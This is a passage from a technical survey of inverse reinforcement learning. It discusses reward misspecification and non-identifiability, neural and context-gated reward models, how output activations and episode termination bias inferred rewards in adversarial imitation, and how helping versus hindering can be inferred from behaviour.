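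The linear form was misspecified for the mixed log, so no linear reward could fit it, however many runs the analyst collected. The problem in the distress-only log is non-identifiability, because a line of rewards fits perfectly. A richer form fixes only the misspecification. In the distress-only log it makes the ambiguity visible, whereas the original linear form would have fitted every run well with a unique weight of 1 on $n$, and the analyst would have concluded that the robot approaches anyone. Adding more products or a neural network would only enlarge the set of rewards that fit.

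Breaking this tie requires runs in which the robot meets people who are not in distress. If it meets 20 such people and approaches 5 of them, the record is about 22,000 times as probable under $(-1,\,2)$ as under $(1,\,0)$. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly treats wrong models of the demonstrator separately from partial identifiability, though it builds on methods that Skalse and colleagues developed for partial identifiability.

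A robot could also ask questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from demonstrations but discard what these imply about features the teacher seems to have neglected, leaving a flat prior on those features' weights. The robot then shows a person pairs of movements that differ in those features and asks which is better. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. They find the neglected features with the test from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. The test examines each feature separately, so I would not expect it to detect that $n$ and $nd$ always coincide.

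### The AND and XOR experiments

Vroman tested what happens when a program assumes a linear reward but the expert's reward is not linear. Her first problem has ten states, some red, some striped, some both and some plain. The expert earns a reward only in states that are both red and striped. At the start, the expert chooses one of four directions, and every other state offers a single action. One action in ten fails and sends the agent back to the start.

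Going right leads through states that alternate between red and striped, starting with red. Going up leads through the same alternation, starting with striped. Going left leads only to plain states. Going down, every third state is both red and striped, and the rest are plain. The expert receives a reward only for going down.

Let $x$ be the linear weight for red and $y$ the weight for striped. Under Vroman's formulas, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no failed actions, going down has a value of $2.69(x+y)$, going left has a value of 0, and going right and going up have an average value of $4.5(x+y)$. If $x+y$ is positive, at least one of right and up is better than down; otherwise, left is at least as good as down. No choice of weights therefore makes down, the expert's direction, the single best one.

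Her modular method can learn rewards of other forms. It keeps a separate reward for each state and adjusts these rewards slightly to make the demonstrations more probable. An ordinary regression program then learns to predict the adjusted rewards from the features, and the method continues from those predictions. Replacing the regression program changes only the family of rewards the method can learn.

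Vroman gave each method between 1 and 625 demonstrations and measured the average reward over 10,000 new runs. Her linear maximum likelihood method did worse than random choice because it always went the wrong way at the start. The modular method with linear regression set both weights to 0 and matched random choice, much like the linear fit to our evenly split log. With a decision tree, which can split on red and then on striped, the modular method behaved optimally after a few demonstrations. It also succeeded with a neural network and with a Gaussian process, which predicts a state's reward from those of similar states. GPIRL, a method based on Gaussian processes that Levine and colleagues developed in 2011, succeeded too.

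The decision tree also gave fairly high rewards to plain states, since the expert often passed through them on the way down. The score measured behaviour in the same problem the demonstrations came from, so it shows that the tree could express a good enough reward but gives little evidence of whether the tree found the expert's actual reward.

GPIRL failed on the second problem. In that problem, an agent moves through a grid of three rooms and can push a block. It earns a reward when the agent is in the red room or the block is in the blue room, but not both, which is an "exclusive or" (XOR). The distress example reverses this rule, because a reward of 1 whenever $n$ and $d$ are equal leads to the same approach rates as our original reward.

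The features specify which rooms the agent and the block are in. Over 100 repetitions, with up to 3,125 demonstrations each, the modular method reached optimal performance with both a neural network and a Gaussian process. GPIRL never did better than random choice. Since the modular method also worked with a Gaussian process, GPIRL probably failed because of how it fits its reward, not because of limits on what a Gaussian process can express.

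When the true reward is simple, a learner that assumes a more complex form needs more data. In another test, the expert wanted only to reach a goal square in a three-by-three grid, and two other features were distractions. A linear learner behaved optimally after 5 training examples, while learners that used products of two or three features needed at least 25. Vroman saw this difference only after she began testing on new grids. On the grid used for the demonstrations, no learner looked too simple or too complicated. She also notes that the best linear fit often gives the right behaviour even when the true reward isn't linear, so an analyst may have no reason to suspect that the linear form is wrong until the robot moves to a new environment.

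### Neural networks as rewards

Listing products by hand soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have 190 pairs. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn the combinations it needs. Most of maximum entropy IRL stays the same. If $\mu_D(s)$ is the number of demonstrated visits to state $s$, $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ the number that the model predicts, and $\theta$ the network's parameters, the gradient is

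$$\sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The difference in visits is positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the model predicts, so the reward there should rise. Backpropagation computes the derivative, which gives the effect of each parameter on that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative is the list of features, and the formula reduces to the difference between demonstrated and predicted feature totals.

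The standard test, Objectworld, resembles the distress example. Coloured objects lie on a 32-by-32 grid. A square has a positive reward if it is within 3 squares of one colour and within 2 of another, a negative reward if it is near only the first colour, and no reward otherwise. Whether the first colour is worth approaching or avoiding therefore depends on whether the second is nearby. Linear maximum entropy IRL could not capture this dependence. The network and GPIRL both did much better, though the network needed more demonstrations and was slightly more prone to overfitting when the grid contained irrelevant colours.

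Wulfmeier and colleagues added a harder test, in which every square is red or blue and a square's reward depends on the colours of the nine squares in its neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A linear reward changes by a fixed amount whenever a given square turns blue, so it cannot represent this pattern. The network outperformed GPIRL, which gave wrong rewards for neighbourhoods it had not seen. It also outperformed a method that builds rewards from logical combinations of features and would have needed 512 such combinations.

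These grids are all random, so the demonstrations contain many combinations of colours. The results are good evidence that a network can correct misspecification, but they don't show how it would treat a combination that no demonstration contains.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, stress that a flexible network can fit many different rewards to the same data. If a demonstrator carries a cup around a laptop, the network may learn a reward for curved paths. They also point out that the features limit what any reward can express, whether it is a weighted sum or a network. A network whose only input is the robot's distance to a person will give the same reward whether or not that person is in distress.

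One remedy is to teach the robot individual features first, then have it learn how to combine them into a reward. To teach distance from a laptop, a person moves the robot's arm from a point above the laptop to places farther away, and the robot learns a function that decreases along each path. Rewards learned this way usually generalised better than those of a network trained only on demonstrations, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

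Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give an example close to our helper and avoider, in which one movement of a robot arm fits both staying near a human and keeping away from a laptop. They ask a language model for a mask marking which parts of the scene matter for the user's instruction, then penalise the reward network if its output changes when the other parts do. Their method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that only fed the instruction into the network. In the distress-only log, a mask that marked distress as irrelevant would leave only the answer "approach anyone", while one that marked it as relevant would still allow every answer in our table.

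### Features that change with context, distances and programs

Some researchers keep the weighted sum and let the features change instead. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a stove, whose distance from a robot arm matters only when the stove is hot. They replace each feature with a calibrated version, a small network that takes the original feature and the whole state and returns a number between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. A calibrated "near" feature could be 1 beside a person in distress, 0 beside anybody else and 0.5 at a distance. With a weight of 2, it reproduces our robot exactly. (A context gate, which the next section covers, instead decides how much each of several rewards counts.)

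The program learns each calibrated feature from questions about that feature alone, such as which of two scenes better respects the distance to the stove. In three simulated tasks, it matched the accuracy of methods that learn from general preferences with a tenth of the preference questions. Twelve people who taught it their own preferences rated the calibrated features above the original ones. Six of them broadly agreed on how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, while the other six held five different views, so a designer could not have written one rule in advance to suit everyone. The program sometimes failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute to random questions that missed important parts of the state space. It learned all of these rewards from comparisons, and the idea has not yet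 been tested on demonstrations.

In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) build interactions between features into the reward with very few parameters. They treat a state's features as a point, learn a second point, and set the reward to $-\tfrac12D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two. With Euclidean distance this adds no interactions, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. In hyperbolic space, where the volume around a point grows exponentially with distance, the squared distance doesn't split up this way, so one feature's effect on the reward can depend on the others.

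A small case shows the difference. Take two features that can each be 0 or 1, and let the learned point be $(1,1)$.

| Distance | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, curvature −1 | −0.66 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.18 |

On Objectworld, the hyperbolic rewards did better than linear rewards, Euclidean distances and a neural network, both before and after the objects moved. Rusu and colleagues then fitted rewards to the walks of 26 visitors through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using each visitor's position and distances to 13 exhibits as features. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the walks best, ahead of a neural network with 1,601 parameters, but the final test used only four walks.

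They also computed the interaction for each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, using the same formula as our $\Delta$. Pairs with larger interactions tended to be those that the same visitors approached closely, with a correlation of 0.52. The linear and Euclidean models cannot show this relation because their interactions are zero by construction. The network, which can express interactions, reached a correlation of 0.21. I doubt that the correlation shows visitors valuing combinations of exhibits, because somebody who likes two exhibits for separate reasons will approach both, and the model fits one reward to all visitors. The model's form is also restrictive, because all 78 interactions come from the same 15 numbers.

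A reward function written as a program can state a condition explicitly. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads expert demonstrations, writes reward functions in Python, and revises those that fail to separate the expert's states from those of other agents. An analyst can read the code to see whether it tests for distress. The rewards also trained capable policies. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, GRACE with GPT-4o scored 5,707, while GAIL, an established imitation method, scored 3,871 with 10 expert trajectories and 5,521 with 200. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL with 200 trajectories scored higher, 6,521 to 5,809. But in the distress-only log, a program that rewards approaching anyone and one that rewards approaching only people in distress would give identical rewards in every recorded state. GRACE's measure of fit would score them equally, so the choice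 between them would depend on the language model's prior.

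## How activation functions affect the inferred reward

Some methods use demonstrations to learn a function that weights each rule according to the current situation, instead of having a condition such as distress written into the program. Guo and colleagues call this an activation function. We will call it a context gate, because in most of machine learning "activation function" means the nonlinear function that a unit in a neural network applies to its input. Activation functions in that usual sense matter here mainly at the output of a reward network, where they determine the range and sign of the rewards the network can give.

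### A separate reward for each norm

In context-sensitive norm IRL, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, each social norm has its own reward function. One norm might be to serve guests who want a drink, and another to leave the other guests alone. The agent's reward is a weighted average:

$$R(s,c)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}g_k(s,c)\,\theta_k\cdot\phi(s),\qquad g_k\ge0,\qquad \sum_{k}g_k=1.$$

Here $s$ is the agent's position, $c$ is the context, $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the position, and $\theta_k$ lists the weights for norm $k$. The index $k=0$ stands for the agent's own task. A small neural network computes the gates $g_k$. In a variant, the agent follows only the reward with the largest gate.

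The method fits the weights and the gate network together by maximum likelihood, assuming a softmax demonstrator. For one recorded action, the gradient for the weights of norm $k$ is

$$\beta\,g_k(s,c)\Big(\nabla Q_k(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s,c)\,\nabla Q_k(s,b)\Big).$$

This is the gradient from Vroman's method multiplied by the gate, so an action changes a norm's weights only in proportion to how active the norm is. The value $Q_k$ is computed as if norm $k$ alone will guide the agent for the rest of the run.

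Keeping the context out of the state saves a lot of computation. A room of 15 by 15 squares has 225 positions. If each of five guests may or may not want something, there are 32 contexts, and a method that adds them to the state has to plan over 7,200 combinations. Guo and colleagues' method plans over the 225 positions once for each norm. But it has to assume that the agent's actions never change the context, although serving a guest would normally end the guest's wish for a drink. The method therefore cannot represent a demonstrator who approaches people to end their distress.

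### The party and the marathon

Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a waiter crosses the 15-by-15 room to the kitchen while guests start to want drinks or snacks at random times. The waiter should go to the nearest guest in need, or avoid all guests if nobody needs anything. In the second, a supply car follows a faster marathon runner along three lanes, each 40 units long. A tired runner stops at a supply location for four time steps, and the car should get there in time. If the runner will pass straight through, the car should keep away.

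Each task had 500 demonstrations. In the marathon, the demonstrator's rationality constant was 15, but the fitting program assumed 5, so the program would need rewards about three times as large to reproduce the demonstrator's choices. Guo and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL, maximum likelihood IRL and Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability for each candidate reward.

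With only one guest or one supply location, all four methods learned to help every time. At the party, they all learned to disturb the guest less often, though maximum entropy IRL did somewhat worse. In the marathon, the car's rate of failing to keep away did not fall under maximum entropy or maximum likelihood IRL, while the gated method kept it at zero throughout training. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the other methods' "inability to differentiate avoiding from helping".

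The experiment's results are about learning when to approach, which can be inferred from a log that records the context. The experiment doesn't compare our helper with our avoider, although that phrase could easily suggest that it does. In both simulations, helping means going to somebody and avoiding means staying away, so the two require different movements. No demonstrator approaches a person in order to avoid something else.

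These results are also weaker evidence about context than the quotation suggests. A reward with a single weight for the supply location could not favour both going there and keeping away, but that limit would also have prevented the two methods from improving at the party, and they did improve there. Guo and colleagues add that both methods failed to keep away far less often than they helped, so they must have responded to the context to some extent. The moving runner or the search for the weights may have caused the remaining failures.

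A car can also keep its failure rate low by never getting near the runner. While the gated method trained on the full marathon task, the failure rate began at zero because the car had not yet learned to approach anybody. It then rose, and took a few hundred episodes to fall again. With five supply locations, the Bayesian car never caught up with the runner, so its failure rate stayed constant. Guo and colleagues didn't test the other two methods with five locations because the running time of those methods grows exponentially with the number of locations.

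### What a gate leaves undetermined

The experiments measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the separate rewards and gates were right. Suppose we knew from a log that the combined reward was exactly $+1$ for approaching a person in need, $-1$ for approaching anybody else and 0 for keeping away. We could still split that reward between two norms in many ways.

| Split | Rewards for approaching (norm 1, norm 2) | Gates, person in need | Gates, other person |
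|---|---|---|---|
| One norm at a time | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Stronger norms | 2, −2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Swapped labels | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Flipped signs | −1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

If nothing limits the gates, we can double any norm's reward and halve its gate without changing the behaviour. Requiring the gates to sum to 1 prevents that simple exchange, but the stronger norms in the second row still satisfy the requirement. Because the combined reward is now an average, at least one norm must give approaching a reward of at least 1, and at least one must give it a penalty of at least 1, but there is no upper limit on either.

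The strength matters if an engineer later switches off the second norm and sets the first gate to 1. With a rationality constant of 1, the robot would then approach people 73.1% of the time under the first split and 88.1% under the second. The analyst can rule out the second split by assuming that each norm acts alone in at least one recorded context. The variant that uses only the largest gate builds in this assumption.

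Guo and colleagues require that gates never be negative, which rules out the flipped signs. Without this requirement, norm 1 could have a negative reward for approaching people and still make the robot help them. Swapped labels are harmless unless somebody uses the norms' numbers to compare two runs of the program. For example, averaging norm 1 from the first row with norm 1 from the third would give a reward of 0 for approaching, which describes neither run.

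A norm whose context never occurs has no effect on the likelihood. If the log contains no fire alarms and the gate for a fire norm is zero throughout, the gradient above is zero, and the norm's weights stay at their initial values. When an alarm does occur, the gate network's estimate of how much that norm should count will also be a guess.

Gates do not make it possible to tell the helper from the avoider either. Suppose a person is on one side of the agent and a hazard is on the other. Lowering both rewards by 1 in every norm lowers each reward's weighted average across the norms by 1 in any context, so the agent steps toward the person as often as before.

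### The range of a network's output

An output activation can break that tie by limiting which rewards the model can express, which has nothing to do with the demonstrator. The demonstrations in the three-cell example fit any pair of rewards $(1+c,\,c)$ for the person and the hazard, including the helper's $(1,0)$ and the avoider's $(0,-1)$. The table shows which of the tied pairs each output activation can express, and the highest probability it allows for a single step toward the person when the rationality constant is 1.

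| Output activation | Range of rewards | Tied pairs it can express | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any number | all | approaches 1 |
| Rectified linear | 0 or more | (1, 0), (2, 1) and others with $c\ge0$ | approaches 1 |
| Negated rectified linear | 0 or less | (0, −1), (−1, −2) and others with $c\le-1$ | approaches 1 |
| Sigmoid | between 0 and 1 | (1, 0), as a limit | 0.731 |
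| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | between −1 and 1 | between (0, −1) and (1, 0) | 0.881 |

A rectified linear function replaces every negative number with 0. A network that ends in one always gives the person a reward of at least 1 here, so an analyst would report a helper. With the sign reversed, the person's reward can never be positive, and the analyst would report an avoider from the same log. Both networks fit the log perfectly, and an engineer may have picked either one to keep training stable, without intending any assumption about motives.

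Any restriction on the reward's range or sign comes only from the output layer. Wulfmeier and colleagues used rectified linear units in the two hidden layers of their reward network, but a negative weight after a hidden layer can still make the reward negative. They point out that the original linear form of maximum entropy IRL is a network with one linear output and no bias term, which restricts neither range nor sign.

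A sigmoid output, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, also limits the size of a preference. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two of them never differ by more than 1, which is the gap that gives our helper its probability of 0.731. In our example, the helper's is the only tied pair in this range, and the network can approach it but never reach it. If the demonstrator instead stepped toward the person 95% of the time, the gap would have to be $\log19=2.94$, and the best fit would stay at about 73% however many runs the analyst collected. The analyst can fix this misspecification by multiplying the output by a constant or assuming a higher rationality constant. The limit is also less restrictive when one choice affects many later rewards. Without discounting, two actions that each lead to ten rewards can differ in value by up to 10.

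An easy check is to fit the reward network to the demonstrations twice, once with an output activation function that is never negative and once with one that is never positive. If both fit equally well, the sign of the inferred reward comes from the activation function rather than from the demonstrations.

### When the length of a run can vary

Changing the helper's rewards into the avoider's means subtracting 1 from each. In general, adding $c$ to every reward in a run of $T$ steps changes the discounted total by

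$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If every run has the same length, this amount is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can affect the length, the shift may change which policies are optimal, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out.

Suppose a robot is one step from a wet floor and two steps from a person. It can move towards either one or wait. The run ends when it reaches one of them or after ten steps. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the person and 0 for anything else, without discounting. The table shows its total reward after we add a constant to the reward at each step.

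| Added to each step | Wet floor (1 step) | Straight to the person (2 steps) | Wait, then go to the person (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| −2 | −2 | −3 | −19 |

Adding 1 to the reward at each step makes the robot put off helping for as long as it can. Subtracting 2 makes it step onto the wet floor, because that ends the run soonest. If the run always lasted ten steps, each total would change by ten times the constant, and going to the person would still score 1 more than stepping onto the wet floor in every row.

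A demonstrator that can choose when to finish therefore reveals something about the constant. If it goes straight to the person when it could have waited, it is unlikely to be getting a large reward for every step. But this inference assumes that everything after the run ends is worth 0. That assumption is another anchor, like the known reward for staying put.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) applies this anchor to values learned from human preferences, where an arbitrary constant can determine whether finishing is desirable. The remedy is to add endless zero-reward steps after each ending. In experiments, these steps moved the learned values toward the right level, and more data moved them closer, but they did not reach it.

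### Reward bias in adversarial imitation

The sign of the output is known to cause problems in adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's policy gets more reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If $x$ is the discriminator's raw output and $D$ is the sigmoid of $x$, the three usual rewards are three different activation functions applied to $x$.

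| Reward | In terms of $x$ | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{x})$ | always positive |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-x})$ | always negative |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $x$ | either |

The first is the usual reward in GAIL, the imitation method mentioned earlier. The last comes from adversarial IRL (AIRL), which tries to recover a reward that carries over to new environments.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how a reward that is never negative can favour taking longer to reach a goal. In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the run. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a probability of $\tfrac12$, the last step $\tfrac23$ and the step back 0. Using natural logarithms, the corresponding rewards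 are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the detour.

An always-negative reward has the opposite problem, since it can never reward an agent for continuing an episode. Even AIRL's reward tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert. The learner may then end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

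Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much a learner could achieve from the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the reward was the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy copied directly from demonstrations. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

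Their remedy is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the end of a run, instead of setting it to 0. A run that ends then receives this reward at every later step, and the learner can find out from the demonstrations whether ending is good. With this change, the arm quickly learned its task. Every run now has infinite length, so by the formula above, a constant shift is harmless again if it includes the state after the end. The overall level of the reward then again cannot be determined.

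### Replies and later tests

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, objected that a run can end in several ways. In one of their tasks, the agent must open the red door out of four, but opening any door ends the run. Their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as picking a door at random. They suggest that the learned reward for finishing is so large that it outweighs the difference between the doors. With AIRL's reward, which can be positive or negative, the agent succeeded 97% of the time.

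In another task, both the goal and a strip of lava ended the episode. Learners trained with the always-positive reward never succeeded. Those trained with a constant negative reward, which required no demonstrations, reached the goal in 65% of episodes, compared with 97% for AIRL's reward. These figures come from only three training runs per method, but they show how easily a learner can appear to have understood the expert when its reward only encourages it to end the episode.

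Jena and colleagues proved that AIRL's reward avoids both biases, but they assumed a perfect discriminator that gives equal and opposite rewards for expert and non-expert actions. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found much worse results in practice. The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to about 1 for the expert.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
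|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, always positive | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| $D$, a sigmoid output | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| $\log D$, always negative | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$, either sign | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

I think the success of the positive reward in Wang's results agrees with Kostrikov and colleagues, although Wang presents it as a conflict. Hopper and Walker2d runs end when the robot falls, so a reward for lasting longer also rewards good walking, as Kostrikov and colleagues had said. HalfCheetah and Reacher runs have a fixed length, and the reward's sign makes almost no difference there. The sigmoid's narrow range does no harm because these learners maximise reward over many steps. The reward's size can still matter. The reward $e^{D}$, which is always at least 1, scored only 0.56 on Hopper, perhaps because it rewarded poor imitation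 too highly.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) supports this reading with a far larger study of more than 500,000 agents trained on ten tasks. In the tasks where better behaviour made runs longer, the always-positive reward did much better than the others when the program ignored the state after a run ended. The advantage disappeared when the program learned a reward for that state, so Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of it came from the reward's bias, not from imitation.

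According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, the test is still unfair when a program learns that reward, because a rule about when a run ends already contains information about the goal. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the run ends when the pole falls, so a program needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. The library therefore blocks training GAIL or AIRL on runs of varying length by default. Likewise, if a robot's run in our hospital ends whenever it reaches a person, the engineer who wrote that rule has already given the program information about the goal.

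The problem persists in recent work. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared several rewards on simulated robots with runs fixed at 1,000 steps and on small arcade games with runs of varying length. AIRL's reward did slightly better than GAIL's on the robots but poorly on the games. They think its mostly negative values led learners to end the games early, though they did not test this separately. They also had a language model search for a better function, and it arrived at

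$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it scored 12.5% higher than GAIL's reward. A plain sigmoid has the same range but did worse, so the range does not explain the whole improvement. Chirra and colleagues attribute the rest to the new function's steeper shape, which gives almost no reward for steps typical of a random policy.

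Engineers also deliberately shift rewards up or down to suit the task. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), a robot arm's run ends when it succeeds, so positive rewards would lead it to delay finishing. The paper recommends setting an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracting that bound, which keeps every reward negative.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) shifts the reward the other way for simulated traffic. A simulated car's run ends if it crashes or leaves the road, so negative rewards encourage both. An earlier version of the method added 5 to every reward. The new one adjusts the constant during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. In an existing driving model, this lowered collisions between vehicles from 1.09%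 to 0.67% on one data set and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. On the second, however, the cars' average distance from where the real ones had gone rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres.

Konstantinidis and colleagues chose the target by trying values from 1 to 39. Higher targets made the simulated cars safer, but on the first data set, targets above 9 made their movements less realistic. The cars' tendency to stay on the road therefore comes partly from this tuning. An analyst who treated the final reward as the human drivers' own would misjudge how much those drivers fear a crash.

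## Inferring concern for another agent's welfare

So far, a helper has been a demonstrator that gets a reward for reaching a person. A robot with this reward would visit somebody who is trying to sleep as readily as somebody who has fallen. In the ordinary sense of the word, a helper wants the other person to do well. Psychologists and economists express this with a weight on the other person's welfare:

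$$u=w_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,w_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{self}}$ is a decision's value to whoever makes it, and $w_{\text{other}}$ is its value to someone else. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) uses this formula for people's choices. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 will give up one unit of their own welfare if the other person gains more than two. Someone with a negative $\lambda$ will give up some of their own welfare to make the other person worse off. Helping then means acting on a positive $\lambda$, and harming means acting on a negative one.

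Children seem to learn the concept of helping early, though perhaps not in their first year. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) found that three-year-olds could tell which of two agents had helped a third by making its task easier, even when the two agents' actions looked similar. Twelve-month-olds showed no sign of expecting a helper to clear the path that would save the other agent the most effort. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a replication across many laboratories, also found evidence against the well-known claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill.

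### The sign of the weight

Suppose a demonstrator can approach a person or keep away, and keeping away is worth 0 to both of them. It approaches in 73.1% of its runs, so with a rationality constant of 1, approaching is worth 1 to it. Let $t$ be the demonstrator's own taste for company and $p$ the person's reward for being in company. The observer then knows only that

$$t+\lambda p=1.$$

| Own taste $t$ | Weight $\lambda$ | Person's reward $p$ | Description |
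|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | helps somebody who likes company |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | cares less about somebody who likes it more |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | harms somebody who dislikes company |
| 1 | 0 | any | likes company and ignores the person's welfare |

Even if the demonstrator is indifferent to company, its behaviour depends only on the product $\lambda p$. A kind visitor will therefore visit a sociable patient as often as a spiteful visitor will visit a solitary one, if $\lambda p$ is the same in both cases.

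The person's own behaviour can determine the sign of $\lambda$. If the person has a rationality constant of 1 and chooses a shared lounge over an otherwise identical empty room 73.1% of the time, then $p$ is 1 and, with $t=0$, so is $\lambda$. If the person chooses the lounge 26.9% of the time, both are −1. The size of $\lambda$ is less certain than its sign because it depends on the rationality constant. With a constant of 2, choosing the lounge 73.1% of the time would give a $p$ of 0.5 and a $\lambda$ of 2.

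To separate $\lambda$ from $t$, the observer needs a second person with different tastes. Suppose Ann likes company ($p=1$) and Ben dislikes it ($p=-1$). Approaching Ann is worth $t+\lambda$ to the demonstrator, and approaching Ben is worth $t-\lambda$. Half the sum of these values is $t$, the demonstrator's own taste for company, and half the difference is $\lambda$, its weight on others' welfare. A helper with $t=0$ approaches Ann 73.1% of the time and Ben 26.9%, while a demonstrator that simply likes company approaches both 73.1% of the time.

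Psychologists usually avoid the problem by setting the payoffs themselves. Qi and colleagues let a participant move a slider to a position $x$, which pays the participant $-ax^2+b_s$ and the other person $2ax+b_t$, where $a$ is positive and all three constants are known. The participant's total utility is then $-a(x-\lambda)^2$ plus a constant, so the best position is $\lambda$. This works because everybody can see the payoffs and the experimenters assume that money measures welfare. An IRL method has to infer the other person's payoffs as well.

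### How people recognise helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, built a model that infers both agents' goals at once. A small agent in a maze wants to reach either a flower or a tree. A large agent may also want one of these objects, or it may want to help or hinder the small one. In the last two cases its reward is

$$R_{\text{large}}=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{small}}]-\text{cost of moving},$$

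with a positive $\rho$ for helping and a negative $\rho$ for hindering. The large agent plans with a model of what the small one is trying to do, and both follow softmax policies. For each combination of goals, the program computes how probable the observed moves are. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each goal. Ullman and colleagues call this inverse planning.

When the large agent pushes the small one onto the flower, it has helped if the small agent wanted the flower and hindered if the small agent wanted the tree. The program weights each possibility by how well it explains the small agent's own steps.

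To compare the model with human judgment, Ullman and colleagues made 24 animated scenes, half of them with a boulder that the large agent could move. Twenty adults watched each scene at four lengths, up to 16 frames, and chose among flower, tree, helping and hindering as the large agent's goal. The rival model did not represent plans and predicted the answers from ten movement cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether the large one was getting closer to the tree. The table shows how well each model's probabilities correlated with the human judgments.

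| Judgment | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping versus hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The cue model did slightly better than inverse planning on object goals, and the two were equally good at telling social goals from object goals. But the cue model often gave helping and hindering about the same probability when people were sure which one they were seeing. It also adapted poorly to new scenes. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.42 when it was trained on scenes without a boulder and tested on scenes with one, and 0.36 when the two sets were swapped. On the complete videos, inverse planning correlated at 0.97 with people's answers and agreed with their top choice in 23 of 24 scenes.

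The model's inferences sometimes differed from the viewers' earlier in a scene. In one scene, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large one came up, pushed it a single step and left for the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because a helper could have saved effort by letting the small agent finish alone. These correlations measure agreement with human observers of scenes that the researchers designed, so they don't show how often people or the model would be right about a real helper.

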